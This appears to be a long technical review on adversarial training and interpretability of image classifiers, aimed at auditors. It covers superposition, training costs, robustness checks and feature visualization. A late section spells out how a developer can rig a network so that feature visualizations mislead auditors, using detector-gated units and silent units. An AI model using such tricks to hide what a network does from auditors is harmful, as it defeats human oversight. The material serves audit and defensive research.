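However, the experiment's design makes this result much less surprising than it sounds. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, so ignoring a strong feature can add up to 6.0² = 36 to the loss, while ignoring a weak one adds at most 0.2² = 0.04, which is 900 times less. The attack's budget was also 10% of the average norm of the whole input, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At 80% sparsity, the average norm is about 13, so the budget is about 1.3, more than six times the largest value a weak feature can have. Dropping the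 weak features therefore adds very little to the loss and leaves more room for the strong ones.

According to Ilyas and colleagues, non-robust features can be very useful for predicting the correct label, whereas the toy network has no labels to predict and its "non-robust" features are simply faint. Elimadi describes these features as an approximation and notes that results can be sensitive to the ratio between the two amplitudes. A better test would make the faint features worth keeping. This could be done by giving them more weight in the loss, which in Elhage and colleagues' original experiments included a weight for each feature's importance.

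Elimadi also ran the experiment with all 100 features on the same scale. The adversarially trained networks still dropped more features than the standard ones at all four sparsity levels, and the unequal stakes can't explain that result. But Elimadi had chosen these levels because they showed the effect consistently. At 70% sparsity and below, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 98% and above, both kept them all.

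The paper also reports that dropped features interfered more with the others than retained ones did. This finding is harder to check because the printed formula doesn't match the description. W has 20 rows and 100 columns, and the formula uses WWᵀ, a 20 by 20 matrix that compares the network's hidden dimensions. Comparing the features requires WᵀW, which is 100 by 100. The printed formula therefore gives 20 totals, one per hidden dimension, which can't be used to calculate an average for the dropped features. Elimadi may have used the right matrix in the code and printed the wrong one.

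The comparison has a further problem if Elimadi first scaled every feature's vector to the same length, as the text seems to suggest. A dropped feature's vector has almost no length before scaling, so its direction could be little more than noise left over from training. Neither problem affects the count of dropped features.

### Evidence that robust models can have more features

The strongest evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They needed a way to measure superposition in networks whose true features are unknown, so they trained an SAE on each layer and calculated how evenly its entries shared the total activation. If pᵢ is the share that belongs to entry i, the number of effective features is

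F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares. F is 4 if four entries have 25% each, but about 2.6 if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, because the weaker entries count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the amount of superposition. A value above 1 means that the layer has more effective features than neurons. In toy networks, values calculated through SAEs correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights.

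Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes against PGD attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On tasks with only two classes, F rose, sometimes to twice its original value, although it should have fallen everywhere if superposition makes networks vulnerable. On tasks with ten classes it generally fell, by up to 60%, especially in early layers. Among networks with one hidden layer, the smallest lost features on every task, while the largest gained them even with ten classes.

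Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes. In the scarcity regime, where the task is hard for a network of that size, adversarial training reduces the number of effective features. In the abundance regime, where the network has capacity to spare, adversarial training increases the number, perhaps because the network adds features that help it resist attacks.

Both patterns appeared within a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training cut the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers, but increased it up to fourfold in the deep layers. When the team made the network a quarter as wide, the increase in the deep layers disappeared.

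This seems to conflict with Gorton and Lewis's result for the same type of network, but one experiment used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the other used CIFAR-10, which has ten. If the outcome depends on the task's difficulty relative to the network's capacity, a ResNet-18 should be much closer to scarcity on ImageNet, where adversarial training should remove features.

The teams also measured different things. Gorton and Lewis measured how accurately a fixed number of SAE entries could reconstruct each set of activations. Bereska and colleagues measured how many entries shared the activation over the whole dataset (F), using SAEs that penalized total activation. A robust network might have a larger collection of features but use only a few for each image. Its SAE could then have both a lower reconstruction error and a higher F. Running both measures on the same pair of networks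 would help settle this, but neither team did.

The fourfold growth is also relative to the standard network. If a layer with 512 neurons went from 50 effective features to 200, it would still have fewer effective features than neurons, so it would not be in superposition by the paper's definition. The growth contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features, but it doesn't by itself show that features in the robust network overlap more.

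Bereska and colleagues warn that their numbers depend on the quality of the SAE and are best used for comparisons. An SAE can split one feature into several entries, which raises F, or miss features. They also couldn't explain why, in some networks, moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below its original level.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features, so having fewer features may not explain why robust models often look clearer to people. They suggest that the training may replace shortcuts that people can't interpret with a richer set of features that they can. Another possibility is that adversarial training improves interpretability only under scarcity. They had no measure of interpretability, so they could not choose between these explanations.

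### Vulnerability without crowded features

Networks can also be vulnerable when they have enough neurons to represent each feature separately. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied inputs that each combined a few active features from a large set, all at right angles to one another. The label depended on the sign of a weighted sum of the active features. They trained a network whose single hidden layer had more neurons than there were features.

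Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training leads many neurons to learn mostly one feature, but that each neuron also picks up a tiny amount of nearly all the others. They call this a dense mixture. It builds up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights slightly towards whatever correlates with the label on average.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its main feature and 0.01 on each of 1,000 others. If ten of the others are fully active, they add at most 0.1. But an attacker who raises all 1,000 by 0.03 adds 0.3, and this change has a slightly smaller ℓ2 norm than switching on one feature fully. The arithmetic is much like that of interference, but the cause is different, because the features don't overlap and the network has enough neurons for all of them. In the proof, standard training leaves the network open to small attacks even with unlimited data.

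According to Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training mostly removes these mixtures, without teaching the network new features or making it abandon the ones it has. They found some support for this in AlexNet and ResNet-34, two larger image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Most neurons' weights pointed in similar directions before and after adversarial training, with a similarity of about 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

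Some similarity is expected, because the adversarial training started from the standard network. But both sets of weights were very different from the random values that standard training started from, so a shared starting point doesn't guarantee similar weights. Allen-Zhu and Li call the measure provisional, and their proof covers only the simple network. Still, if purification is the main effect, Elimadi's toy network, which became robust by discarding most of its features, is a poor guide to real networks.

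Superposition can nevertheless cause vulnerability on its own, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built a toy classifier that compresses evidence for several classes into a few dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. If Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ is the direction that represents class j, the most effective small perturbation for changing the answer from class j to class k is proportional to

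Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

This changes every part of the input whose direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes, including parts that are evidence for an unrelated class. The perturbations that PGD found matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

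Their experiments also bear on Casper's objection that the number of features might be what matters. A network with six classes in two dimensions was 31.0% accurate under attack, while a less crowded one with ten classes in five dimensions was 87.2% accurate, even though it had more classes for an attacker to exploit. At least in this setting, crowding seems to matter more than the number of features.

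The evidence from more realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image model, with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions correlated strongly (0.89) with an attack's effects on the other classes. For example, one attack that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the layer had ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16.

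But the extra dimensions barely made the networks more robust. Between the narrowest and widest versions, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, while accuracy under a small attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted images improved greatly over the same range, so the team argued that the vulnerability to attack isn't just a lack of capacity. The small gain under attack also suggests that overlap in this last layer wasn't the main reason the networks were easy to fool, though crowding in earlier layers, which the team didn't measure here, might have been. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

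### What each account predicts for large models

If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, making a large model robust should reduce the overlap between its features, and SAEs should describe its activations more accurately. The model should also become less capable, because superposition lets a network do some of the work of a much larger one. Gorton and Lewis think this trade-off would be unavoidable. If Elimadi's explanation applies here too, the model would lose its fainter features first, and an auditor would find fewer features because the model really had fewer.

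The two-regime account makes a less definite prediction. Large language models have wide layers, but predicting text from the whole internet is a demanding task. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the number of useful features grows with a model's capacity, so superposition persists, and they conjecture that attacks on large models can still exploit it. If so, large models would remain in the scarcity regime, and robust training would remove features. Bereska and colleagues raise the possibility that very large models escape the limits on capacity, in which case robust training might add features instead. Nobody can yet calculate in advance which regime a given language model is in, so either result would fit the account.

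Feature purification predicts that a robust model would keep roughly the same features in a cleaner form. Extra width alone wouldn't protect a standard model, because the vulnerable network in the proof already has more neurons than features. Auditors might benefit most when they use tools that follow gradients, such as feature visualization, because faint patterns can spoil the images these tools produce.

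Comparing only the number of features in a standard and a robust model can't distinguish between all these possibilities, because adversarial training could replace many features without changing the total. Bereska and colleagues propose training a single SAE on both models, which would let researchers see which features survive adversarial training, which disappear and which are new.

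## Making an image classifier robust for study, and what it costs

Anyone using adversarial training for an audit must first decide which model to make robust. The developer can adversarially train the model that people will use. The auditor can instead fine-tune a robust copy just for study, or leave the classifier unchanged and add a denoiser, a second network that cleans up each image before the classifier receives it. The choice determines how directly the findings apply to the deployed model and who must accept lower accuracy.

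### Which model to make robust

If the developer deploys the robust model, auditors study the same weights that people rely on, so any flaw they find is also in the product. But every user gets a less accurate classifier, because adversarial training discourages the network from using predictive but fragile patterns. The developer also has to commit to adversarial training before the main training run.

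If auditors study a robust copy, users can keep the more accurate standard model. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may remove a flaw or introduce one. Auditors can test the original for any flaw they find in the copy. For example, if a synthesized image suggests a trigger, they can paste that trigger into photographs and see whether the deployed model changes its answer. They can't do this for a flaw that fine-tuning removed, because it won't appear in the copy. The effects of fine-tuning can also be uneven. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 classifiers cope with structural changes to images but not with changes in colour.

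Another way to get a copy is to train one from scratch. Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, did this because outsiders don't know exactly how a pretrained model was trained, which makes comparisons unreliable. This approach is sensible for general research on adversarial training but poorly suited to an audit, because the new model would lack any backdoor that someone put directly into the deployed weights.

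*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the denoiser as a way to make existing classifiers provably robust without retraining them. The developer can remove the denoiser after the audit, leaving users with the original classifier. The method did almost as well as training the classifier itself to handle noise, but only when the researchers had full access to the classifier. An outside auditor who can only send images to an online service should expect weaker results. Someone also has to train the denoiser. A later version uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), errors build up when a diffusion model removes noise over many steps, so the result can differ substantially from the original image.

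The auditor is then studying two networks at once. An image synthesized through both may look natural only because the denoiser has learned what photographs look like, and so may hide features the classifier depends on, as Ilyas and colleagues warned.

### Choosing a norm and a budget

Unlike an ℓ∞ budget, an ℓ2 budget lets an attacker concentrate a large change in one place. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, ranks CIFAR-10 models mainly under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255. Boychev used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) also used mainly ℓ2 budgets, ranging from 0.01 to 5. Shifting every value in an ImageNet photograph by 2/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, uses an ℓ2 budget of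 about 3.

A developer who wants a defence bases the budget on how much an attacker could change an image without being noticed. If nobody expects an attack, the budget has to be large enough to stop the model from relying on patterns that people can't see, but small enough to preserve the details being audited. For example, a backdoor trigger that shifts every value in an ImageNet photograph by 0.005 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.9. Training with a budget of 3 penalizes the model for reacting to this trigger, so the backdoor may disappear from the copy. A trigger that changes a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 0.5 has a norm of about 8.7, well outside the budget.

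Salman and colleagues found some evidence that the best budget depends on the task. When they adapted networks trained on ImageNet to twelve other image datasets, the best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly a tenth as large for the other ten. They suggested that tasks that depend on fine detail need smaller budgets. In support of this, the differences between the datasets mostly disappeared when they first shrank all the images to the same low resolution. However, they measured accuracy, and the most accurate model on a new task may not be the easiest to understand. Their models are public, so an auditor can compare visualizations at several budgets before paying for any training.

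Another problem with very large budgets is that the attack may change what the image shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best model within a budget of 8/255. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. Some showed no clear object, and others clearly showed an object of a different class. Preliminary results suggested that attacks during training also produce such images, in which case the model learns from wrong labels.

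### Attack steps, clean images and when to stop

Adversarial training needs a strong attack on each training image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet models on attacks that took a single gradient step, and the models became robust only to other single-step attacks. Most later work uses several steps. Salman and colleagues used three steps of size 2ε/3, just enough in total to cross the full width of the permitted range. Three steps are still common for ImageNet, including in the models that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines. Ten are usual for CIFAR-10, where training takes less compute, and Boychev used twenty.

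The basic method trains only on attacked images. A popular alternative, TRADES, also uses clean ones. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times a measure of how much the attack changes the model's output, so a larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5. An auditor making a copy for study might prefer a lower value, because a copy that gets many ordinary photographs wrong is a worse guide to the original, even though users don't depend on the copy's accuracy.

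Knowing when to stop matters more in adversarial training than in standard training, where longer runs usually do no harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robustness on new images peaks and then declines, even as the model gets better at resisting attacks on its training images, which they call robust overfitting. Accuracy under attack fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% by the end of training on CIFAR-10, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and more gradual cuts didn't prevent the decline.

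The remedy is to set aside some images, attack them regularly during training, and keep the version of the model that does best on them. With this early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, and Rice and colleagues concluded that it also matched almost all the other improvements published since PGD training. Boychev instead kept the version with the highest average of clean and robust accuracy. It was 85% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.2% for the standard model, and 64.6% accurate under attack. An auditor could also compare visualizations from several saved versions, since the most robust version doesn't necessarily produce the clearest ones.

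### How much computation it takes

An ordinary training update has three parts that take roughly the same amount of computation. The forward pass calculates the network's output, one backward pass carries the gradient back through the activations, and another calculates the gradient for the weights. An attack step changes the image and leaves the weights alone, so it needs only the first two. With k attack steps and a loss that uses only attacked images, the attack costs 2k and the update costs 3. Compared with standard training, the cost is therefore

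(2k + 3) / 3

Training takes 3 times as much compute with three attack steps, and about 5.7 times as much with seven. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler rule of k + 1 for k attack steps, which treats each step as taking as much compute as a full update. *Fast is better than free* (2020) rounds this to k. Shafahi and colleagues also published training times, which can be used to check both rules.

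| Attack steps | (2k + 3) / 3 | k + 1 | Measured training time, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 3 | 2.5 (CIFAR-100) |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4 | not measured |
| 7 | 5.7 | 8 | 6.9 (CIFAR-10), 6.4 (CIFAR-100) |
| 10 | 7.7 | 11 | not measured |

The measured times fall between the two rules. Real programs also spend time on work other than these passes, and some calculate weight gradients during the attack and then discard them. TRADES takes more computation because it also processes the clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the computation for an update with ten attack steps as equal to 27 forward passes, or 9 times that of a standard update. Under the formula, the fifty-fold increase that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues mention would require more than 70 steps, far more than the recipes above use.

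The computation required also grows in proportion to the length of training. Salman and colleagues trained for 90 passes through ImageNet, which with three attack steps takes about as much computation as 270 ordinary passes. Three of the four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were trained for 300 passes, equivalent to about 900 ordinary ones.

Shafahi and colleagues avoided most of the extra computation. Their "free" method calculates the gradients for both the weights and the image in a single backward pass, then updates the weights and the perturbation together. Because a single step makes a weak attack, the method repeats each batch m times in a row, strengthening the perturbation each time. It makes only 1/m as many passes through the data to keep the total number of updates the same. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes,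 compared with 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The free model was 86.0% accurate on clean images and 46.8% under a 20-step attack, against 87.3% and 45.8% for the PGD model. On ImageNet, the team needed one workstation with four graphics processors for about two days, while earlier groups had used 53 or 128 processors.

The result is slightly weaker under stronger attacks. RobustBench lists free training at 41.5% accuracy under attack and Mądry and colleagues' original method at 44.0%. That difference may be acceptable for a copy that only auditors will use, since free training is seven times faster.

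Training with one attack step also takes relatively little compute, about 1.7 times as much as standard training, but it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still appearing robust to the single-step attack used in training. Researchers are still working on this problem, which is distinct from robust overfitting. *SORA* (2026) proposes another fast method and includes plain one-step training partly as a baseline for how well other methods avoid catastrophic overfitting. Anyone using a fast method should therefore run a multi-step attack on held-out images throughout training.

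### How much accuracy the model loses

The 2020 models from Salman and colleagues are old by current standards but still useful, because the team trained the same networks in the same way at many budgets. The table gives their clean accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. The last two networks are versions of ResNet-50 two and four times as wide.

| Network (2020) | Standard | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ2, ε = 1 | ℓ2, ε = 3 | ℓ2, ε = 5 | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
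|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 53.1 | 45.6 | 52.5 | 42.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 56.1 | 63.9 | 54.5 |
| WRN-50-2 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 66.9 | 60.9 | 68.4 | 60.8 |
| WRN-50-4 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 69.7 | 65.2 | – | – |

With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, which the table leaves out, every network lost about a point of accuracy or less. Larger networks lost less at every budget shown. At ε = 3, ResNet-18 lost 16.7 points and the widest network lost 8.2. ShuffleNet, a compact network designed for phones, lost 21.4 points, falling from 64.3% to 42.9%. Developers of small models would therefore give up the most accuracy for robustness.

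The loss of accuracy doesn't always carry over to other tasks. When Salman and colleagues kept the ImageNet networks fixed and trained only a new final layer for CIFAR-10, the best robust network was 95.5% accurate and the best standard one 81.3%. When they retrained the whole network, the figures were 98.7% and 97.7%. Robust networks matched or beat standard ones on most of the twelve datasets tested. A developer adapting a public model to a narrower task might start from a robust one without losing accuracy. However, the team adapted the networks with ordinary training, which isn't designed to preserve robustness, so whatever made the original easier to interpret could fade.

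Newer models do considerably better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with standard ones. The most robust ImageNet model was 78.8% accurate on clean images and 62.1% accurate under attack with a budget of 4/255. The 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than standard models with the same architecture, with differences ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The true loss of accuracy may be somewhat larger, because for some of the standard models Bunzel used accuracies from an original training recipe although an improved one exists. The best standard model of any kind reached 91.0%, but it was trained on additional data, which nearly all the robust models lacked.

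Much of the progress seems to have come from larger and newer architectures. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines ordinary and adversarial training, raised the clean accuracy of a robust ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 65.5%, with slightly better robustness. That is only 1.6 points above the ResNet-50 Salman and colleagues trained for the same budget in 2020. An auditor who needs a robust copy of an existing model has to keep its architecture, so the older figures may be the better guide.

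Even the best models for small images still fail on a large share of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best entry on RobustBench in April 2026 was Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model, which classified 93.7% of images correctly without an attack and 73.7% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best figures were 75.2% without an attack and 42.7% under attack.

### What more scale would buy

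Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further CIFAR-10 models could improve. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted the results to a formula of the form

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E come from the fit, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the artificial images. The formula helped the team train models more efficiently. With the same training computation as the previous record holder, one was over three times smaller and about one point more robust.

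The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 images that had fooled their best model and estimated that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images. They concluded that the limit comes largely from attacks that change what an image shows. Without the 727 images they judged invalid, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

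Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The best model took a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extends the trend to almost a billion times more computation. It also comes from one type of network and one set of tiny images. The exact number deserves little weight, but the estimate is still good evidence that developers can't expect to remove the vulnerability by using more computing power with the same method.

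Scaling up standard training doesn't solve the problem either. Zimmerli tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and ten times as many parameters reduced it by 13.4%. None of the attacks, which included masks, corruptions and changes of style, used the models' gradients, so the models are probably much more vulnerable to PGD than these results suggest.

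An auditor doesn't necessarily need human-level robustness. Researchers first noticed clearer saliency maps and visualizations in models that were much less robust than today's best. These scaling studies didn't measure whether people understand a model better at a level of robustness that is affordable to train, which is what matters for an audit.

### Checking that the robustness is real

A model can resist PGD without being robust if its gradients are masked, meaning they no longer point towards adversarial examples. Attacks that follow the gradients then fail, but others may succeed. Masking matters to an auditor even if nobody plans to attack the model, because it could ruin the images produced by feature synthesis, which also follows gradients, and because the model may still rely on all the fragile patterns that adversarial training was meant to remove.

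The usual first test is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients. If the gradient-free attack does better than the others, masking is a likely cause, because gradients should help the attacker on a properly trained model. More steps and random restarts should make little difference. When Shafahi and colleagues increased the attack from 20 steps to 100, the free model's accuracy fell only from 46.8% to 46.2%. They also plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose fastest in the direction the attack had chosen, as it should if the gradients are informative. Accuracy should eventually fall to zero as the budget increases, because an attacker who can change every pixel completely can always fool the model.

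A related problem is label leaking, and a warning sign of it is higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues named the problem after seeing this in models trained on single-step attacks. The attack uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, so the model can learn to recover the label from the perturbation itself.

Some defences can only be tested properly with an attack designed for them. RobustBench lists accuracy under the strongest known attack next to the AutoAttack score, and the two sometimes differ widely. One defence built on an existing robust model scored 71.3%, but its accuracy fell to 64.2% when testers added images that fooled the original model. Another fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when testers used more restarts and added an attack that doesn't rely on gradients. MeanSparse, a method that removes small variations in a trained model's activations,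 scored 75.3% on CIFAR-10 but 73.1% against an attack that works around this step, which put it below the model it was meant to improve. The best ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.1% may be too high.

Passing these tests shows only that a model is robust to the kind of change tested. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD was 48.7% accurate under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but only 17.0% accurate at 16/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine types of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

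Using the denoiser usually involves adding random noise to the image. The organizers of RobustBench normally exclude defences that use randomness, since these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They make an exception for defences with a mathematical guarantee, which denoised smoothing can provide. But the guarantee applies to the whole procedure, in which the classifier votes on many copies of an image that have been noised and then denoised, and the classifier that people use without this procedure remains as easy to fool as before.

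## What people can read from feature visualizations of robust models

Once a robust classifier has passed these tests, feature visualization is a natural first tool for auditing it, because the method follows the classifier's gradients and adversarial training changes those gradients directly. The resulting pictures look much clearer, but they may not help people predict what the classifier will do. The best evidence on that comes from one large experiment.

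### Gradient ascent and image priors

Suppose a(x) is the activation of a unit when the network receives image x. Feature visualization starts from noise, a grey square or a photograph and repeatedly changes the image to raise a(x):

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · ∇ₓa(xₜ) / ‖∇ₓa(xₜ)‖

Each step moves the image a distance α in the direction that raises the activation fastest. Unlike an attack, this search doesn't have to keep the total change small. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps of length 1 with a budget of 1,000, which never limits the search because two images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most 388 apart.

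On a standard network, the search usually ends in patterns that people can't recognize, so researchers add image priors, which are assumptions about what a picture should look like. One common method is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random between steps. A pattern then has to keep activating the unit despite these changes, and most faint pixel-level patterns don't. Other methods smooth the image or its gradients, or search only among images that a separate generator network can produce.

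These priors make the pictures more attractive, but realistic fur in a picture may come from the prior rather than the unit. Engstrom and colleagues also found that, even with priors, pictures for the second-to-last layer of standard networks showed few recognizable concepts.

### Why robust models need fewer priors

The gradients of robust models tend to follow the visible parts of an object. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned, and Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed an explanation for them in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible images and form a curved surface, or manifold, among them. A small change to a photograph of a dog is on-manifold if it gives another realistic image, such as one with slightly darker fur. Most possible changes are off-manifold and make the photograph noisier.

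The gradient of a model's output f splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, at right angles to each other. If someone adds very weak random noise with variance σ² to every value in the image, the average squared change in the output is about σ²‖∇f‖². The off-manifold noise accounts for σ²‖∇f_off‖² of this. Its share of the response is therefore

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

This is also the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold component. So a model is insensitive to off-manifold noise, relative to other noise, exactly when its gradient points mostly along the manifold.

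For example, suppose an image has 150,528 values and 1,000 independent directions lie on the manifold. If a unit is equally sensitive in every direction, 99.3% of its gradient's squared length is off-manifold, and each step of feature visualization adds mostly noise. If training makes the unit 50 times less sensitive in each off-manifold direction, the off-manifold share falls to about 6%. Most of each step then changes the image in ways that real images vary, so a prior has less to correct.

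Adversarial training discourages sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why it should affect on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity differently. Srinivas and colleagues explain the difference using a simpler penalty on the length of the gradient. A model needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell real images apart, so reducing it raises the ordinary loss. Off-manifold sensitivity doesn't improve accuracy on real images, so training can remove it without raising that loss. They present this as an argument rather than a proof.

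They tested it on ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, using another network to estimate the manifold. With little or no robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. With stronger training, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. At still higher strengths, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

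Srinivas and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which point towards more realistic images. The two were most similar at an intermediate level of robustness. An auditor who wants clear pictures therefore shouldn't simply choose the largest budget.

Penalizing classifiers' gradients directly or training them to cope with random noise made them robust off the manifold in the same way. This supports the suspicion that regularization explains much of the visual clarity.

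The theory is a limited explanation of feature visualization because it describes very small changes to real images, whereas feature visualization may start from noise and change the image a lot. The similarity scores came from a neural network. Earlier work had found that this network's scores match human perception well, but the study did not test whether people could predict anything by looking at the gradients.

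### Inverting, visualizing and editing representations

Engstrom and colleagues showed what an auditor can do by following the gradient without priors. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and on a version of it with nine broad classes, using an ℓ2 budget of 3. They then studied each image's representation R(x), the list of activations in the second-to-last layer. The classifier's answer depends only on this list.

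In representation inversion, the search starts from an image x₁ and changes it until its representation matches that of a target image x₂:

min over δ of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

On a standard network, the search produced an image that still looked like x₁ but had nearly the same representation as x₂. An auditor therefore can't assume that two images look alike just because such a network represents them alike. On a robust network, the result looked like x₂, even when x₂ belonged to a class absent from the training data. The search also couldn't match the target closely until the change was much larger than the small perturbations used in training, so the effect of adversarial training extended far beyond them.

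Engstrom and colleagues next maximized single components of the representation. In the robust networks, maximizing a given component produced the same recognizable concept from different starting images. The concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the component most, which is some evidence that the generated pictures weren't merely products of the search.

Researchers also edited photographs to raise one component of the model's representation, stopping when it exceeded all the others. This added features such as stripes or red limbs while preserving most of the scene. An auditor could use this method to test a hypothesis, for example by adding stripes to a photograph of a horse and checking whether the classifier's answer changes to "zebra".

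Nearly all of this evidence is pictures. The team chose many of the components and starting images at random, so the figures aren't just the best cases. But the researchers judged what the pictures showed themselves, and didn't test whether other people could use the pictures to predict a component's behaviour.

### How a clear picture can be wrong

A developer can also tamper with visualizations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that classified photographs almost normally but produced misleading pictures. One method adds a small detector E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. If unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts, the developer can combine them into a new unit:

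A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the doughnut term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so A equals D. The auditor sees a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in every real image.

The detector distinguished synthetic images from photographs with 99.5% accuracy, because the two look different at every stage of the search. When the researchers tampered with the whole last layer of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), the model's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no detector, adds units that stay inactive on photographs and become active only when activations reach the unusually high levels produced by feature visualization. With this method, all 512 units in one layer of a standard ResNet-50 produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy didn't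 change.

In an appendix, Geirhos and colleagues tried to manipulate visualizations of a robust ResNet-50, which Salman and colleagues had trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The detector was trained only on visualizations of the standard Inception-V1, but it was 99.2% accurate on those of the robust network, which is enough for the feather and doughnut trick to work.

Silent units were slightly harder to use in the robust network because photographs and synthetic images produced more similar activations there, and some photographs activated a unit more strongly than its visualization did. The researchers had to let the added units respond to a few photographs, which lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 63.8%. All the units in the layer still produced nearly identical visualizations, so robustness gave almost no protection against a dishonest developer.

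Visualizations may also mislead when nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues checked whether a visualization for a class, such as "cat", activated the same units in Inception-V1 as photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was about as low as between photographs of different classes, and it rose only in the last third. They reported this check only for Inception-V1, a standard network. Repeating it on a robust network would help show whether that network's clearer visualizations also reflect how it processes photographs.

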